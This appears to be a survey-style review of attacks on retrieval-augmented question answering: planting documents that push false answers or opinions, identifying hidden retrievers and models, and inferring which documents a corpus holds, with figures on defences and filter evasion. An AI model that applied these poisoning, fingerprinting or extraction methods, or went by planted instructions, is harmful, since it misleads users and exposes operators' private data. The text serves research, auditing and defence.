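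Song and colleagues used F1 to measure how well the surrogate reproduced the target's top three documents. When both lists have three documents, F1 is the share they have in common.

| Surrogate for Co-Condenser | Factual questions | Stance questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the first stage | 26.67 | 48.00 |
| After both stages | 58.67 | 88.33 |

On average, the fully trained surrogate agreed with the target on about 1.8 of three documents for factual questions and 2.7 of three for stance questions. Song and colleagues attribute the higher figure to the distinctiveness of documents on controversial topics. The size of the corpus probably matters too, since a surrogate has far fewer wrong documents to choose from when there are about 20 per topic than when there are millions of web passages.

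To prepare a document, a small program replaces words one at a time, choosing from synonyms and words in the question. It learns from a reward that increases when the surrogate's relevance score rises and when a language model's reply draws more on the document, and decreases if the meaning changes too much. On average, it changed 4.2% of the words in a factual document, or about five words out of 110.

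The results below are for Llama-3. Success is the product of the first two percentages, as in the earlier split between retrieval and generation.

| Attack on factual questions | Document retrieved | Answer changed, once retrieved | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReGENT | 65% | 69.2% | 45% |
| ReGENT without the second stage of surrogate training | 30% | 70.0% | 21% |
| ReGENT without the reward for influencing the reply | 65% | 61.5% | 40% |
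| A plain statement of the target answer | 84% | 47.6% | 40% |
| A planted instruction to give the target answer | 99% | 33.3% | 33% |
| A planted instruction that also dismisses the other documents | 92% | 45.6% | 42% |

With two other language models, ReGENT succeeded on 44% and 40% of factual questions. On stance questions, its success rate ranged from 41% to 47%. The 47% comes from the corpus of 2,000 documents, and the highest rate in the corpus of 8.8 million was 45%, although the study's introduction describes nearly 50% success from one document in the larger corpus.

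Removing the second stage of surrogate training cut the attack's success rate from 45% to 21% on factual questions and from 47% to 22% on stance questions. On factual questions, the entire loss was in retrieval, the part a surrogate retriever should affect.

The comparison with the plain statement is much less favourable. Simply adding a sentence that gives the false answer worked on 40 of the 100 factual questions, with no surrogate and no training. The standard error of a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ questions is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 5 percentage points for both 45% and 40%. For the difference between two independent rates it is

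$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{100}+\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{100}} \approx 0.07.$$

The 5-point gap is therefore less than one standard error, and its 95% interval runs from about 9 points in favour of the plain statement to 19 points in favour of ReGENT.

Both attacks used the same questions, so a paired comparison could be more precise, but it would need the results for each question. Even with those results, the data couldn't establish that ReGENT misleads this system more often than a plain false sentence does. At best, ReGENT succeeded on every question where the plain statement did and on five more. If the attacks were equally good, each of those five questions would be equally likely to favour either attack, and all five would favour the same one with probability $2 \times 0.5^5$, or about 6%. Any other overlap consistent with the totals gives a higher probability. The data do support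 the effect of the finer surrogate training, since a fall of 24 points is almost four standard errors.

The surrogate made it possible to promote a document with small, natural-looking changes. On stance questions, the attacker copied an existing document with the desired view and changed about 3% of the copy. Three annotators rated the naturalness of ReGENT's documents at 4.49 out of 5 on factual questions and 4.22 on stance questions, while documents with planted instructions averaged 1.81 or lower.

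This advantage is also narrower than it seems. The annotators didn't rate the plain statements, which may have looked natural enough. For the factual questions, GPT-4o first wrote a complete document containing the false answer, repeating this until one ranked outside the top three. Since nobody has seen that document before, changing only five of its words doesn't hide much. Small changes are more useful when a reader might recognize the original or an administrator might compare versions.

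### Learning from the answers alone

RIPRAG, by Lv and colleagues, trains a small language model to write documents that make the target system give a false answer, without training a surrogate retriever. In each round, the model writes a document containing the false answer, and the attacker plants it, asks the question, and rewards the model if the system gives that answer. Over many rounds, the model becomes more likely to write documents like those that succeeded. The attacker never needs to see a retrieved passage, and the reward reflects every part of the target system that affects the answer, including any reranker and the language model that generates the answer.

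The difficulty is that early attempts nearly always fail, and a reply that is almost always "no" carries little information. Lv and colleagues therefore add a second reward, which the attacker can compute locally. It depends on whether the document contains the target answer and on how well it matches the question's keywords by BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. The combined reward for a document is

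$$\mathcal{R} = \lambda\, r_{\text{success}} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{similarity}},$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Without the similarity reward, success fell from 72% to 9% on one question set, from 82% to 24% on a second and from 78% to 6% on a third. RIPRAG does without a trained surrogate, but it depends heavily on a fixed guess about what retrievers look for.

Lv and colleagues also compared the model's attempts across questions during training. A common method compares only documents written for the same question, so the model learns nothing when they all earn the same reward. Suppose two documents for one question both earn 0 and two for another both earn 1. Within each question, both documents are average, but across all four the mean is 0.5, so the first pair counts as worse than average and the second as better. When Lv and colleagues went back to comparing within questions,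 success on the three sets fell to 17%, 61% and 14%.

The reward doesn't require the text to look natural. The study prints only one planted document, which begins by describing the answer it's meant to produce. It then gives the birth years of two writers, 1859 and 1933, and concludes that the second was born first. This document might well mislead a language model, but a human reviewer would probably notice it at once.

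Optimizing documents on a poorly matched surrogate retriever can work less well than using no surrogate. Lv and colleagues also tested a version of PoisonedRAG that optimizes its documents on Contriever, against a target that used different retrievers. With one planted document, it succeeded in 30% of cases on average over 12 combinations of question set and language model, compared with 36% for the version that just includes the question in the document. They attribute the lower rate to both the mismatch and the garbled wording that this optimization tends to produce.

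RIPRAG's averages were much higher, at 74% in the same tests, but this doesn't show that direct feedback beats a well-trained surrogate. Lv and colleagues compared RIPRAG only with the versions of PoisonedRAG, and Song and colleagues tested ReGENT on different questions and required the text to stay natural.

### What the attacks cost

The two approaches use their queries differently. Song and colleagues used 6,837 questions for the first stage of surrogate training and found that 20 examples were enough for the second. The attacker can ask these questions before planting any documents and can use the same surrogate for every later target. For 100 target questions, this averages about 69 queries each. Training takes roughly four hours on one or two data-centre processors, and preparing a document takes 1 to 15 minutes.

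The true total is higher than 6,837 because the attacker also has to test documents on the target. For stance questions, Song and colleagues tested the candidate documents until one entered the top three, and the 6,837 doesn't include those tests.

RIPRAG's hundreds to thousands of training rounds may use fewer queries than ReGENT's surrogate, but each round also leaves planted documents in the corpus. A site that reviews new documents, or limits how many a user may add, would obstruct RIPRAG long before a limit on questions did. A surrogate attack is more vulnerable to limits on questions and to any measure that stops the system from disclosing its passages. Chen and colleagues avoid the issue by letting their attacker query the system without limit.

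### Rerankers, hybrid search and defensive prompts

A reranker can undo much of what an attack on the retriever achieves. Liu and colleagues tested a reranker that processes the question and document together. Of the attacked documents that had entered the top 100, it placed only 2.1% in the top ten. Since 69.9% had entered the top 100, about 1.5% of all the attacked documents reached the top ten, compared with 31.2% before reranking. The same calculation for Wei and colleagues gives about 6%, down from 36.1%. Ordering the top 100 at random would put 10% of the entrants in the top ten, so in both studies the reranker moved the attackers' documents down.

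Other tests found much less protection. Song and colleagues report success above 40% both against a system that searched by keyword and reranked with Co-Condenser and against a hybrid search that combined the two. Each test used only 50 questions, so the margin of error is about 14 points. Co-Condenser is also the embedding model that ReGENT attacked in the main experiment, which makes it an easy reranker to fool.

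Lv and colleagues compared a simpler system that used Contriever and a reranker with a more complex one that merged the results of two other embedding models and then reranked them. The averages below cover the same 12 combinations of question set and language model.

| Attack | Simpler system, three planted documents | Simpler system, one | More complex system, one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonedRAG | 56% | 37% | 36% |
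| RIPRAG | 72% | 73% | 74% |

PoisonedRAG's average results hardly change in the complex system, although the paper describes a severe deterioration. Nearly all of the decline came from planting one document instead of three. Both systems had a reranker, so the comparison doesn't measure what reranking contributes.

The type of document each attack used probably explains much of the disagreement about rerankers. Liu et al. and Wei et al. promoted documents that mostly had little to do with the question, which a reranker can detect. PoisonedRAG and RIPRAG plant documents that address the question directly but give a false answer. Because a reranker scores relevance rather than truth, the false answer doesn't count against them.

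Changing the search query helped somewhat. With two language models and the complex system, RIPRAG's average success rate fell from 81% to 67% when the system rewrote questions before searching. It fell to 58% with HyDE, which has a language model write a hypothetical answer and uses that answer as the search query. The most effective defence was RobustRAG, in which the language model answers from each passage separately and the system discards answers that too few passages support. A single planted document can't succeed against this defence, and even with three, RIPRAG's average success rate was 25%.

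RobustRAG was less effective against changes of opinion than against false facts. FlippedRAG still succeeded on 40% of topics when pushing opinion towards "pro" and 47% when pushing it towards "con". Chen and colleagues explain that a false fact usually depends on one specific answer, which the system can outvote, whereas many words and phrases can convey an opinion.

Song and colleagues also tested a defensive prompt that told the model to be alert to documents that try to force an answer. The prompt sharply reduced the success of planted instructions, which had been the strongest attack on stance questions, with up to 98% success. ReGENT's success rate fell only slightly, as one would expect, since its documents contain no instructions to the model.

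## Identifying the retriever and the language model by their behaviour

A downloaded copy of a hidden retriever ranks passages just as the original does, whereas a surrogate trained on the retriever's results reproduces its rankings only partly. An attacker needs the retriever's name to download it, and finding that name from the system's behaviour is called fingerprinting.

Extraction builds a copy of a model or recovers facts about its construction. For example, *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) infers details of a language model's architecture. Fingerprinting instead picks a name from a list of candidates, which requires far less information. But the right name may not be on the list, so a usable method must allow for the answer "none of these".

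Garra and colleagues designed their method, TellTail, around that requirement. They put 53 retrievers behind a target system, one at a time. The attacker could run 19 of them, so "none of these" was the right answer for the other 34. The attacker names a candidate if it is the only one to pass a test, answers "none of these" if no candidate passes, and abstains if several do. Abstentions count as failures. TellTail has two strategies for the main tests, which used a corpus of about 8.8 million web passages.

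### Comparing passages on ordinary questions

If the interface shows passages, the attacker can ask ordinary questions and look for the candidate retriever that would have returned the same passages. The attacker doesn't have the real corpus, so they pool all the passages the target returned and have each candidate rank this small collection for the same questions.

This works because removing lower-ranked passages doesn't change the top of a ranking. If $\mathcal{D}'$ is any part of the corpus $\mathcal{D}$ that still contains the top-k for question $q$, then

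$$R_k(q,\mathcal{D}') = R_k(q,\mathcal{D}).$$

The right candidate should therefore reproduce every list exactly, so the attacker can reject any candidate that gets even one list wrong. An exact match is no longer guaranteed if the system rewrites queries or uses a reranker. Garra and colleagues tested a deployed product that did both, and they used only the other strategy.

When the interface showed at least two passages in order for each question, 20 questions gave the right result for all 53 retrievers. With ten ordered passages, one question was enough. Ten passages can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so a wrong candidate is unlikely to match by luck.

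Without the order of the passages, the choice of questions matters much more. Suppose the system returns two passages per question, and the attacker asks about the town's bridge and then about baking bread. The pool contains passages A and B, which date the bridge, and two recipes. Almost any retriever would return A and B for the bridge question, so every candidate passes and the attacker learns nothing. If the second question is about the river's ferry instead, the pool might contain A, B and the ferry passage C. Different candidates may then return different passages for the same question, because all three are on nearly the same subject.

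The results fit this explanation. With 20 unrelated questions and unordered lists, success never rose above 58%, even with 50 passages per list. With 20 questions about Harry Potter, success was 69.8% with three passages and about 95% with five.

A corpus on a single subject has a similar effect. On about 2,400 medical passages, random medical questions identified the retriever with 100% success from unordered lists of more than five passages. Lists of three passages were enough when the questions were unrelated to medicine, presumably because no passage was an obvious match. A company help desk's corpus is probably more like this one than like the open web, so its retriever may be easier to identify than the main results suggest.

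### Questions that work on one retriever only

The second strategy is for interfaces that show only a few passages or none. For each candidate, the attacker prepares a separate set of questions by adding text to ordinary ones. An optimization program chooses the added text to move that candidate's embedding of the question towards an unrelated passage. A question about the bridge might then retrieve a bread recipe. If the target returns the recipe, it probably uses that candidate.

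This is evidence only if the same question fails on other retrievers. Without restrictions, the program mostly reused words from the unrelated passage, and those words made other retrievers return the passage too. Garra and colleagues therefore barred it from using the passage's words and others close to them in meaning, which for most candidates ruled out half the vocabulary. The table shows how often the unrelated passage reached the top three.

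| Words allowed in the added text | On the intended retriever | On other retrievers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any | 99.4% | 56.2% |
| None close to the passage's content | 91.4% | 3.0% |

The restricted questions work slightly less often but are much better evidence of which retriever the system uses. Suppose the attacker initially thinks two retrievers are equally likely, and a question prepared for one of them succeeds. That retriever is then $99.4/56.2 \approx 1.8$ times as likely as the other if the question was unrestricted, and $91.4/3.0 \approx 30$ times as likely if it was restricted.

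Poor transfer between retrievers makes it harder to attack by planting documents, as it did for the optimized version of PoisonedRAG, but it helps with fingerprinting, where the attacker wants a question that works on only one retriever.

When the interface shows only answers, the attacker steers the retriever towards a whole topic instead of one passage. Each query asks the system to describe the passages it received, adds a question about something unrelated, such as George Washington, and ends with the optimized text. Garra and colleagues optimized this text to retrieve passages about Harry Potter and used a second language model to judge whether the answer described passages entirely on that topic. On the intended retriever, an average of 90.4 of the top 100 passages were about Harry Potter, compared with 3.8 on the others.

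### How good the identifications are

The table gives the main results. The third row from the bottom is the strictest of the controlled tests, and the last row describes a trivial attacker who sends no queries.

| What the attacker sees | Type of question | Questions sent | Right results out of 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordered list, two or more passages | Ordinary | 20 | 53 (100%) |
| Unordered list of three | Ordinary, on one topic | 20 | 37 (69.8%) |
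| Unordered list of three | Optimized | 400 | 50 (94.3%) |
| Answers only | Optimized | 190 | 49 (92.5%) |
| Answers only, in a deployed product | Optimized | 190 | 44 (83.0%) |
| Nothing; always answers "none of these" | – | 0 | 34 (64.2%) |

An attacker who always answered "not on the list" would be right 64% of the time, because 34 of the 53 retrievers were not on the attacker's list, so success rates should be compared with that figure. Unrelated questions without ordering did worse, at 58%, and 69.8% is only slightly better. The rates above 90% are still impressive. However, Garra and colleagues chose the vocabulary restriction after trying several values and gave two candidates their own settings, so an attacker who hadn't done this tuning might do somewhat worse.

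The number of optimized questions grows with the number of candidates. The answers-only attack uses ten per candidate, so a list of 100 would need 1,000. The ordinary questions are the same for every candidate, so for these a longer list adds only work on the attacker's own computer.

Some errors came from confusing closely related models. Questions optimized for nomic-v1.5 worked every time on nomic-v1, an earlier release that was not on the list, so no pass mark could have separated the two. This mistake might matter little to an attacker, since text that works on one release may well work on the other, but it matters more to a customer who wants to know exactly which version a provider runs. The attack also mistook gte-base for bge-base in the tests that showed passages, and Garra and colleagues found no clear reason for that.

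### A deployed system

Garra and colleagues then tried the answers-only attack on their own installation of OpenWebUI, a popular application for asking questions about a collection of documents. They loaded it with several computer science textbooks and a Harry Potter novel, which supplied 13.7% of the passages. The application divided the documents into passages in its own way and rewrote questions before searching. The researchers also turned on a reranker that cut 100 passages to three.

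Of the nine errors, three were failures to identify a retriever on the list, and six were false identifications of retrievers that weren't on it. The attack therefore identified 16 of the 19 listed retrievers and correctly returned "none of these" for 28 of the 34 others. If it gave no name for the three it missed, it named a retriever 22 times and was right 16 times, or 73%. This figure would matter to an attacker deciding whether to attempt a retriever-specific attack. The false identifications may be partly due to the collection having only two topics, since anything that moved a question away from computer science could only move it towards Harry Potter.

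Query rewriting caused most of the decline in the attack's performance. Before rewriting, 183 of the 190 questions filled the top three results with Harry Potter passages on the retriever they were made for, but only 160 did so afterwards. Of the 23 questions that stopped working, 18 belonged to the three retrievers that the attack failed to identify.

The attacker probably reduced the loss by sending a message before each question that told the application to leave the next one unchanged. This helped because OpenWebUI uses the recent conversation when it writes search queries. An operator could rewrite each question without using the earlier messages, but the system would then handle genuine follow-up questions badly. Shortening the question would also help the operator. When the researchers kept only the first half of the optimized text, the share of questions that filled the top three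 results with the intended topic fell from 96% to 35%. With a quarter of the text, it was 2%.

Reranking had almost no effect. In 6,395 pairs of runs in which the retriever received the same search query, adding the reranker never changed whether all three final passages were about Harry Potter. In the attacks that promoted one off-topic document, a reranker could place a better document above it. Here, even with rewriting, the intended retriever returned 100 passages that were all about Harry Potter for 134 of the 190 questions, so the reranker had no other passages to choose from.

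The experiment covers only systems that search mainly by embedding, not hybrid search that also uses keywords. The optimized text often looks like gibberish, which an operator could filter out, although Garra and colleagues think an attacker could make it more natural. The answers-only attack also requires the attacker to know a topic that the corpus covers. This is easy when users upload the documents themselves and usually easy for a public help desk, but it may be harder for a private archive.

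### Identifying the language model

The simplest way to identify the language model is to ask for its name, but *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found this unreliable. Only one of the 42 model versions tested gave its exact version. Several named another company's model, usually because their developers had trained them on text from that model, and an operator can also instruct a model to give a false name. Consistent wrong answers can still help with identification. For example, Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, called itself GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answered Phi.

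A good fingerprinting question gets different answers from different models and similar answers from the same model in different applications. Write $o_{v,s}(q)$ for the answer of version $v$ in an application with settings $s$, which include the operator's instructions and the amount of randomness, and $d$ for a distance between texts. The attacker wants

$$\mathbb{E}\,d\big(o_{v,s}(q),\,o_{v',s}(q)\big)\ \text{large} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\,d\big(o_{v,s}(q),\,o_{v,s'}(q)\big)\ \text{small}.$$

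"What is the capital of France?" gets a consistent answer from each model but doesn't help tell models apart, because nearly all of them give the same answer. A request for a random story may get inconsistent answers, because one model can write a different story each time. Questions about the model's origin and requests that its safety training makes it refuse work well on both counts. Refusals are particularly stable, since an operator's instructions rarely affect them, and their wording differs between models.

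Pasquini and colleagues selected eight questions from a pool of about 50. They simulated 75 applications for each model version, with various instructions, randomness settings and prompt templates, and trained a small classifier on the answers. The test applications used different instructions, settings and templates from the training ones. The classifier identified the right version 95.3% of the time, and about 90% of the time with only three questions. Accuracy was lowest for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, because the classifier confused it with other developers' fine-tuned versions of it.

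This result isn't directly comparable with TellTail's, because the classifier had to choose from 42 names that always included the right one. A second version compares the answers with a database of stored fingerprints, so users can add new models without retraining it. It was right 91% of the time for models used in its training and 81.2% for models added afterwards. A further step for detecting models missing from the database was right about 82% of the time.

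The figures are also weaker evidence about question answering systems than about plain chatbots. Four in five of the prompt templates were empty, and the rest simulated either RAG or step-by-step reasoning. If the classifier made no errors with the empty templates, its overall accuracy of 95.3% implies about 76% accuracy with the rest, and its accuracy on RAG alone could be lower still. The simulated passages were random SQuAD entries, so the tests didn't cover a real retriever that returns passages related to the fingerprinting question.

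All 42 versions are from 2024 or earlier. In a later test, *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to trace 22 suspect models to the models they came from. LLMmap ranked the right parent first in five cases and in the top three in 11. It had learned to tell versions apart, including fine-tuned ones, but tracing a model to its parent requires recognizing what they have in common. The result gives reason to doubt that LLMmap can prove somebody copied a model, but not that it can identify an unmodified model behind an application.

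Identifying the language model helps an attacker even when it is a commercial model that nobody can download. The attacker can practise the attack on the same model through the developer's own interface, where a help desk's limit on questions doesn't apply.

### Hiding which model is in use

Pasquini and colleagues tested a defence that replaces any answer containing a model's name, its developer's name or a typical refusal phrase. The replacement is either a fixed sentence or the answer of another model chosen at random. Both versions more than halved LLMmap's accuracy, and answers from other models worked better because they misled the classifier.

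But the attacker could restore roughly the original accuracy by replacing both kinds of question with others. Pasquini and colleagues also tried random everyday requests, such as rewriting a sentence or summarizing a paragraph. The attack then needed more queries but still reached high accuracy, and an operator can't block such requests without making the service useless. The defence also makes the service worse for honest users, since it alters legitimate refusals and any answer that happens to mention an AI company.

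Garra and colleagues leave the design of a defence for retrievers to future work. They advise operators not to treat the retriever's identity as a secret, and to defend against the attacks that depend on knowing it. This advice seems right, because their method worked well even when the interface returned only answers. Query rewriting makes identification harder, but in their test the method still identified most retrievers.

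### Checking what a provider serves

Customers can use the same techniques to check whether they are getting the model they pay for. This is a concern with resellers, who pass requests on to a language model and could substitute a cheaper one. The customer's task is easier than the attacker's, because the customer only has to confirm or reject one model.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by asking for numbers at the edge of its knowledge, which it recalls consistently, whether rightly or wrongly. Facts that every model knows can't distinguish between models, and models may guess inconsistently at facts that none of them knows. Across 16 commercial services, the method flagged all 155 model substitutions that would make economic sense for a provider, and it never rejected a service that ran the right model. In easier cases, it detected providers that diverted as little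 as 5% to 10% of traffic to another model.

Zhu et al. (2026), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare the service with an authentic copy of the model that the customer runs locally. In a rank test, if the two models are the same, a score computed for the service's answer should be equally likely to fall anywhere among the scores of the local answers. With nine local answers, the service's answer would then have a one-in-ten chance of scoring highest, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so on three independent questions in a row. This method cannot be used for models whose parameters are secret, because the customer needs a genuine copy.

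A dishonest provider might try to recognize test questions and send only those to the genuine model. LLMmap's unusual questions and TellTail's optimized ones would be easy to spot. Zhu et al. therefore avoid recognizable patterns in their queries. For the same reason, a customer checking a retriever would do better with ordinary questions on one topic, if the interface shows enough passages.

A failed test doesn't prove fraud. Zhu et al. also detect quantization, which stores a model's parameters with less precision to make it cheaper to run. Whether a quantized model counts as the advertised one depends on what the provider promised.

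### Detecting whether a service uses retrieval

An outsider may not know whether a question answering system uses a retriever at all. Garra and colleagues mention RAG-ID, which Jiang, Shen and colleagues introduced in *Open Schrödinger's Closed Box* (2026). RAG-ID detects whether a service uses retrieval and can help identify the language model and the document collection.

A model may answer a question correctly from what it learned in training. A correct answer about something that happened after training is better evidence of retrieval, though the operator may have put the information in the model's instructions. If a TellTail question about George Washington produces a description of passages about Harry Potter, the system has almost certainly retrieved something. But if no question produces such a mismatch, the attacker can't tell a service without retrieval from one that uses keyword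 search or an unlisted retriever, because TellTail returns "none of these" in all three cases.

A service may also retrieve passages but make little use of them. *RePCS* (2025) proposes a black-box check for this and reports a ROC-AUC of 0.918 on the Prompt-WNQA benchmark. This means that, given a random case of little use and a random case of normal use, the check scores the first higher about 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The check is therefore useful for comparing many answers, but it leaves considerable doubt about any single one.

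## Finding out what documents the system holds

In membership inference, the attacker already has a document's text and only wants to know whether it is in the corpus. An attacker who wants to learn what the whole corpus says often starts with little more than the system's general subject, and usually needs hundreds of queries or more.

Parametric memory complicates both tasks because the model may have learned the answer in training. A correct answer about a document is therefore evidence that the system holds it only to the extent that the system would have answered wrongly without it.

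### Three tests for a single document

Suppose a local historian has written an essay about the town's old ferry and wants to know whether the town's help desk holds a copy. The simplest test is to ask. *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen, 2024) does this with one query per document, which includes the document's text and asks whether that text appeared in the material given to the model. Including the text makes the document easy to retrieve, and the retriever found over 95% of the documents that were in the corpus. The result also depends on whether the language model correctly answers the question about its input.

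The table shows how often three models answered yes to the best of five wordings in each case. The corpus held either 8,000 medical conversations or 8,000 emails, and another 2,000 of each were left out for comparison.

| Model | Medical, document present | Medical, document absent | Email, document present | Email, document absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-UL2 | 100% | 61% | 100% | 56% |
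| Llama-3-8B | 95% | 20% | 78% | 30% |
| Mistral-7B | 42% | 10% | 61% | 17% |

Flan-UL2 never missed a document, but it also claimed to have most of the documents it didn't have, so its "yes" means very little.

Liu, Zhang and Long (2025), in *Mask-based Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, hide 5 to 20 words of the document and ask the system to fill them in, instead of relying on the model's own report. The attack again takes a single query. The masked text is still similar enough to the original to retrieve it, and a model with the original in its input can copy the missing words.

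The method divides the document into equal parts and hides the word in each part that a small language model finds hardest to predict, because a word like "the" can be guessed without the document. It also allows for misspellings, since a model asked to restore a misspelled word tends to correct it. On medical conversations, the system restored about 90% of the hidden words when the document was in the corpus and about 20% when it wasn't. The ROC-AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.68 when the hidden words were chosen at random.

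The masking test's false alarm rate is harder to establish. The study describes a test set split evenly between documents in the corpus and documents outside it, but the accuracy, precision and recall it reports are consistent with each other only if about 70% to 80% of the test documents were in the corpus. If so, the test wrongly identified as present about 6% of the absent medical conversations and somewhere between 30% and 45% of the absent documents in two collections of web passages and Wikipedia articles.

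*Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses questions an ordinary user might ask. A language model reads the document, writes a short description of its subject and produces 30 yes-or-no questions about its details. Each query combines one of these questions with the description, which helps the system retrieve the document. For the historian's essay, the questions might include whether the ferry carried livestock and whether it ran on Sundays. A second language model answers all 30 questions with the document in view, which gives the attacker an answer key.

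If $r_i$ is the system's reply to question $i$ and $g_i$ the answer in the key, the document's score is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}[r_i = g_i] - \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[r_i = \text{“don't know”}]\Big).$$

The score subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ for each declined question because a system without the document often declines to answer, which is stronger evidence of absence than a wrong answer. For example, if $\lambda$ is 0.5, a system that gets 24 questions right, gets 4 wrong and declines 2 scores 0.77, while one that gets 10 right, gets 5 wrong and declines 15 scores 0.08. The attacker sets the pass mark by scoring documents of the same kind that are known not to be in the corpus.

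### Error rates and detection

Naseh and colleagues compared the three tests on collections of medical and scientific texts, with four small language models. The systems rewrote every query before searching. Asking outright was right only 52% to 55% of the time in most cases, when guessing would give 50%, but 73% to 81% of the time with Llama 3.1. The ROC-AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.91 for masking and from 0.93 to 0.995 for natural questions.

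A more demanding measure is the share of the corpus's documents that a test identifies when its threshold allows only 1% false alarms. Natural questions identified 26% to 91% of the documents, depending on the model and collection. They identified more than masking did with three of the four models on every collection. With Llama 3.1, the results depended heavily on query rewriting.

| Collection | Masking, no rewriting | Masking, with rewriting | Natural questions, no rewriting | Natural questions, with rewriting |
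| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NFCorpus | 91.7% | 37.0% | 48.5% | 50.7% |
| TREC-COVID | 75.1% | 47.8% | 32.5% | 29.2% |
| SCIDOCS | 99.0% | 79.8% | 78.1% | 67.2% |

When queries were not rewritten, masking was clearly the better test. Rewriting made it much less effective, even though the retriever still found the right document almost every time. The probable reason is that masking relies on the exact wording of the query, while a question about whether the ferry ran on Sundays can be paraphrased without changing its meaning.

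The main advantage of natural questions is that they are hard to detect. The next table shows how often two filters flagged each kind of query. The filters were GPT-4o, given instructions and examples for recognizing attempts to probe hidden material, and Lakera Guard, a commercial filter for manipulative prompts.

| Test | Queries per document | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by Lakera Guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
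| Asking outright | 1 | 100% | 16.0% |
| Masking | 1 | 92.8% | 97.4% |
| Natural questions | 30 | 1.2% | 5.0% |

These rates are per query, so they understate the chance of detecting a test that needs 30 queries. If each query had an independent 1.2% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag in 30 would be about 30%. At 5% per query, it would be about 79%. But a single flag would be weak evidence of such a test, since Lakera Guard also flagged 12.6% of ordinary questions from a medical chat service. A better clue might be that all 30 queries open with the same description and ask for the same form of answer, but the filters checked each query separately and so couldn't detect this pattern.

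The questions and the answer key cost the attacker less than two cents per document at January 2025 prices. The method needs a fairly long and specific document, because two or three lines don't contain enough detail for 30 different questions.

### What ten correct answers are worth

The strength of the evidence depends on how often the system would be right without the document. Let $p_1$ be the chance of a correct answer when the document is in the corpus, and $p_0$ the chance when it isn't. If the answers are independent and $c$ out of $n$ are correct, the evidence favours membership by a factor of

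$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{c}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-c}.$$

Suppose a system answers 90% of the questions correctly with the document and 20% without it. These figures are invented, though they resemble the results for masked words. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that the system holds the document by 4.5, and ten in a row multiply them by $4.5^{10}$, or about 3.4 million. If the system can answer 85% of the questions from parametric memory alone, each correct answer multiplies the odds by only 1.06, and ten in a row by about 1.8.

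| Correct without the document | Factor for ten out of ten | Factor for nine out of ten | Questions typically needed to reach 100 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 3.4 million | 95,000 | 4 |
| 50% | 357 | 40 | 13 |
| 85% | 1.8 | 1.1 | 420 |

The last column assumes that the document is in the corpus and that the system still gets a tenth of the questions wrong. The middle row shows what to expect when the system guesses at yes-or-no questions, which is one reason a test of that kind needs more than a handful of questions.

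The odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this factor. If the historian starts out thinking there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the help desk has the essay, a factor of 3.4 million makes the odds about 3,400 to 1 in favour, while a factor of 1.8 leaves them at about 560 to 1 against.

The starting odds matter even more to someone who tests many documents. If ten of 10,000 tested documents are in the corpus, a method that finds 90% of them at a 1% false alarm rate would correctly identify nine and wrongly identify about 100. Fewer than one in ten of its positive results would be right.

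### Well-known texts and near-duplicates

A famous text is a poor candidate for such a test, and so is an obscure text about well-known facts, because the model may have learned the contents in training. Naseh and colleagues describe a medical document that was not in the corpus, about which Llama 3.1 answered 23 of 30 questions (77%) correctly without any retrieved passages. That is not far from the hopeless case in the last row of the table. The historian would learn nothing by asking when the bridge opened, but might learn a lot by asking the price of the last ferry ticket, if no other source gives it.

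An attacker who has identified the language model can try the questions on it without retrieval and discard those it gets right. This still gives only an approximate $p_0$. Llama 3.1 answered fewer questions correctly with irrelevant passages than with none, so its score without retrieval can overstate how well it would do in a RAG system that lacks the document. Such an overestimate makes the test more conservative.

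Near-duplicates are a bigger problem, because they break the assumption that the answers are independent. Suppose the historian's essay isn't in the corpus, but there is a 1% chance that a close paraphrase is, and that the paraphrase supports correct answers just as well. Then the chance of ten correct answers without the essay is about

$$0.01 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.99 \times 0.2^{10} \approx 0.0035,$$

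compared with $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ when the essay is there. The factor drops from 3.4 million to about 100. More questions won't raise it any further, since the paraphrase would answer those correctly too.

This happened in the experiments with one scientific paper that the test wrongly identified as present in the corpus. The retriever returned the same similar paper for all 30 questions. Among absent documents that closely resembled one in the corpus, those with a closer resemblance tended to score higher. Naseh and colleagues had removed near-duplicates of the absent documents from the collections before testing. A company's files probably contain many drafts, summaries and copies, so the false alarm rate there could be well above the one measured.

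Questions about facts can't distinguish a text from a paraphrase that preserves those facts. Masking should do somewhat better because it tests wording, but names and technical terms, which are among the hardest words to guess, are also the most likely to appear unchanged in a paraphrase. In many cases, these tests can establish at most that the corpus holds the document or something very much like it.

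### Mapping a corpus one question at a time

To learn what an unseen corpus contains, an attacker can ask ordinary questions and use each answer to choose the next question. Following up on the latest answer can lead away from what the corpus covers. For example, if a software company's help desk system attributes a fault to another firm's product, further questions about that product may retrieve nothing useful. Building questions from keywords in earlier answers keeps them on the corpus's subject, but often retrieves the same few documents again.

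In *Connect the Dots*, the attacker records what it has learned as a graph of entities and their relations, then looks for gaps. If the answers so far give fixes for two software faults but not for a third, it next asks how to fix the third. It favours parts of the graph where earlier questions revealed a lot of new information, and parts it has barely explored. A language model turns each choice into an ordinary-sounding question, and the attacker drops questions too similar to earlier ones.

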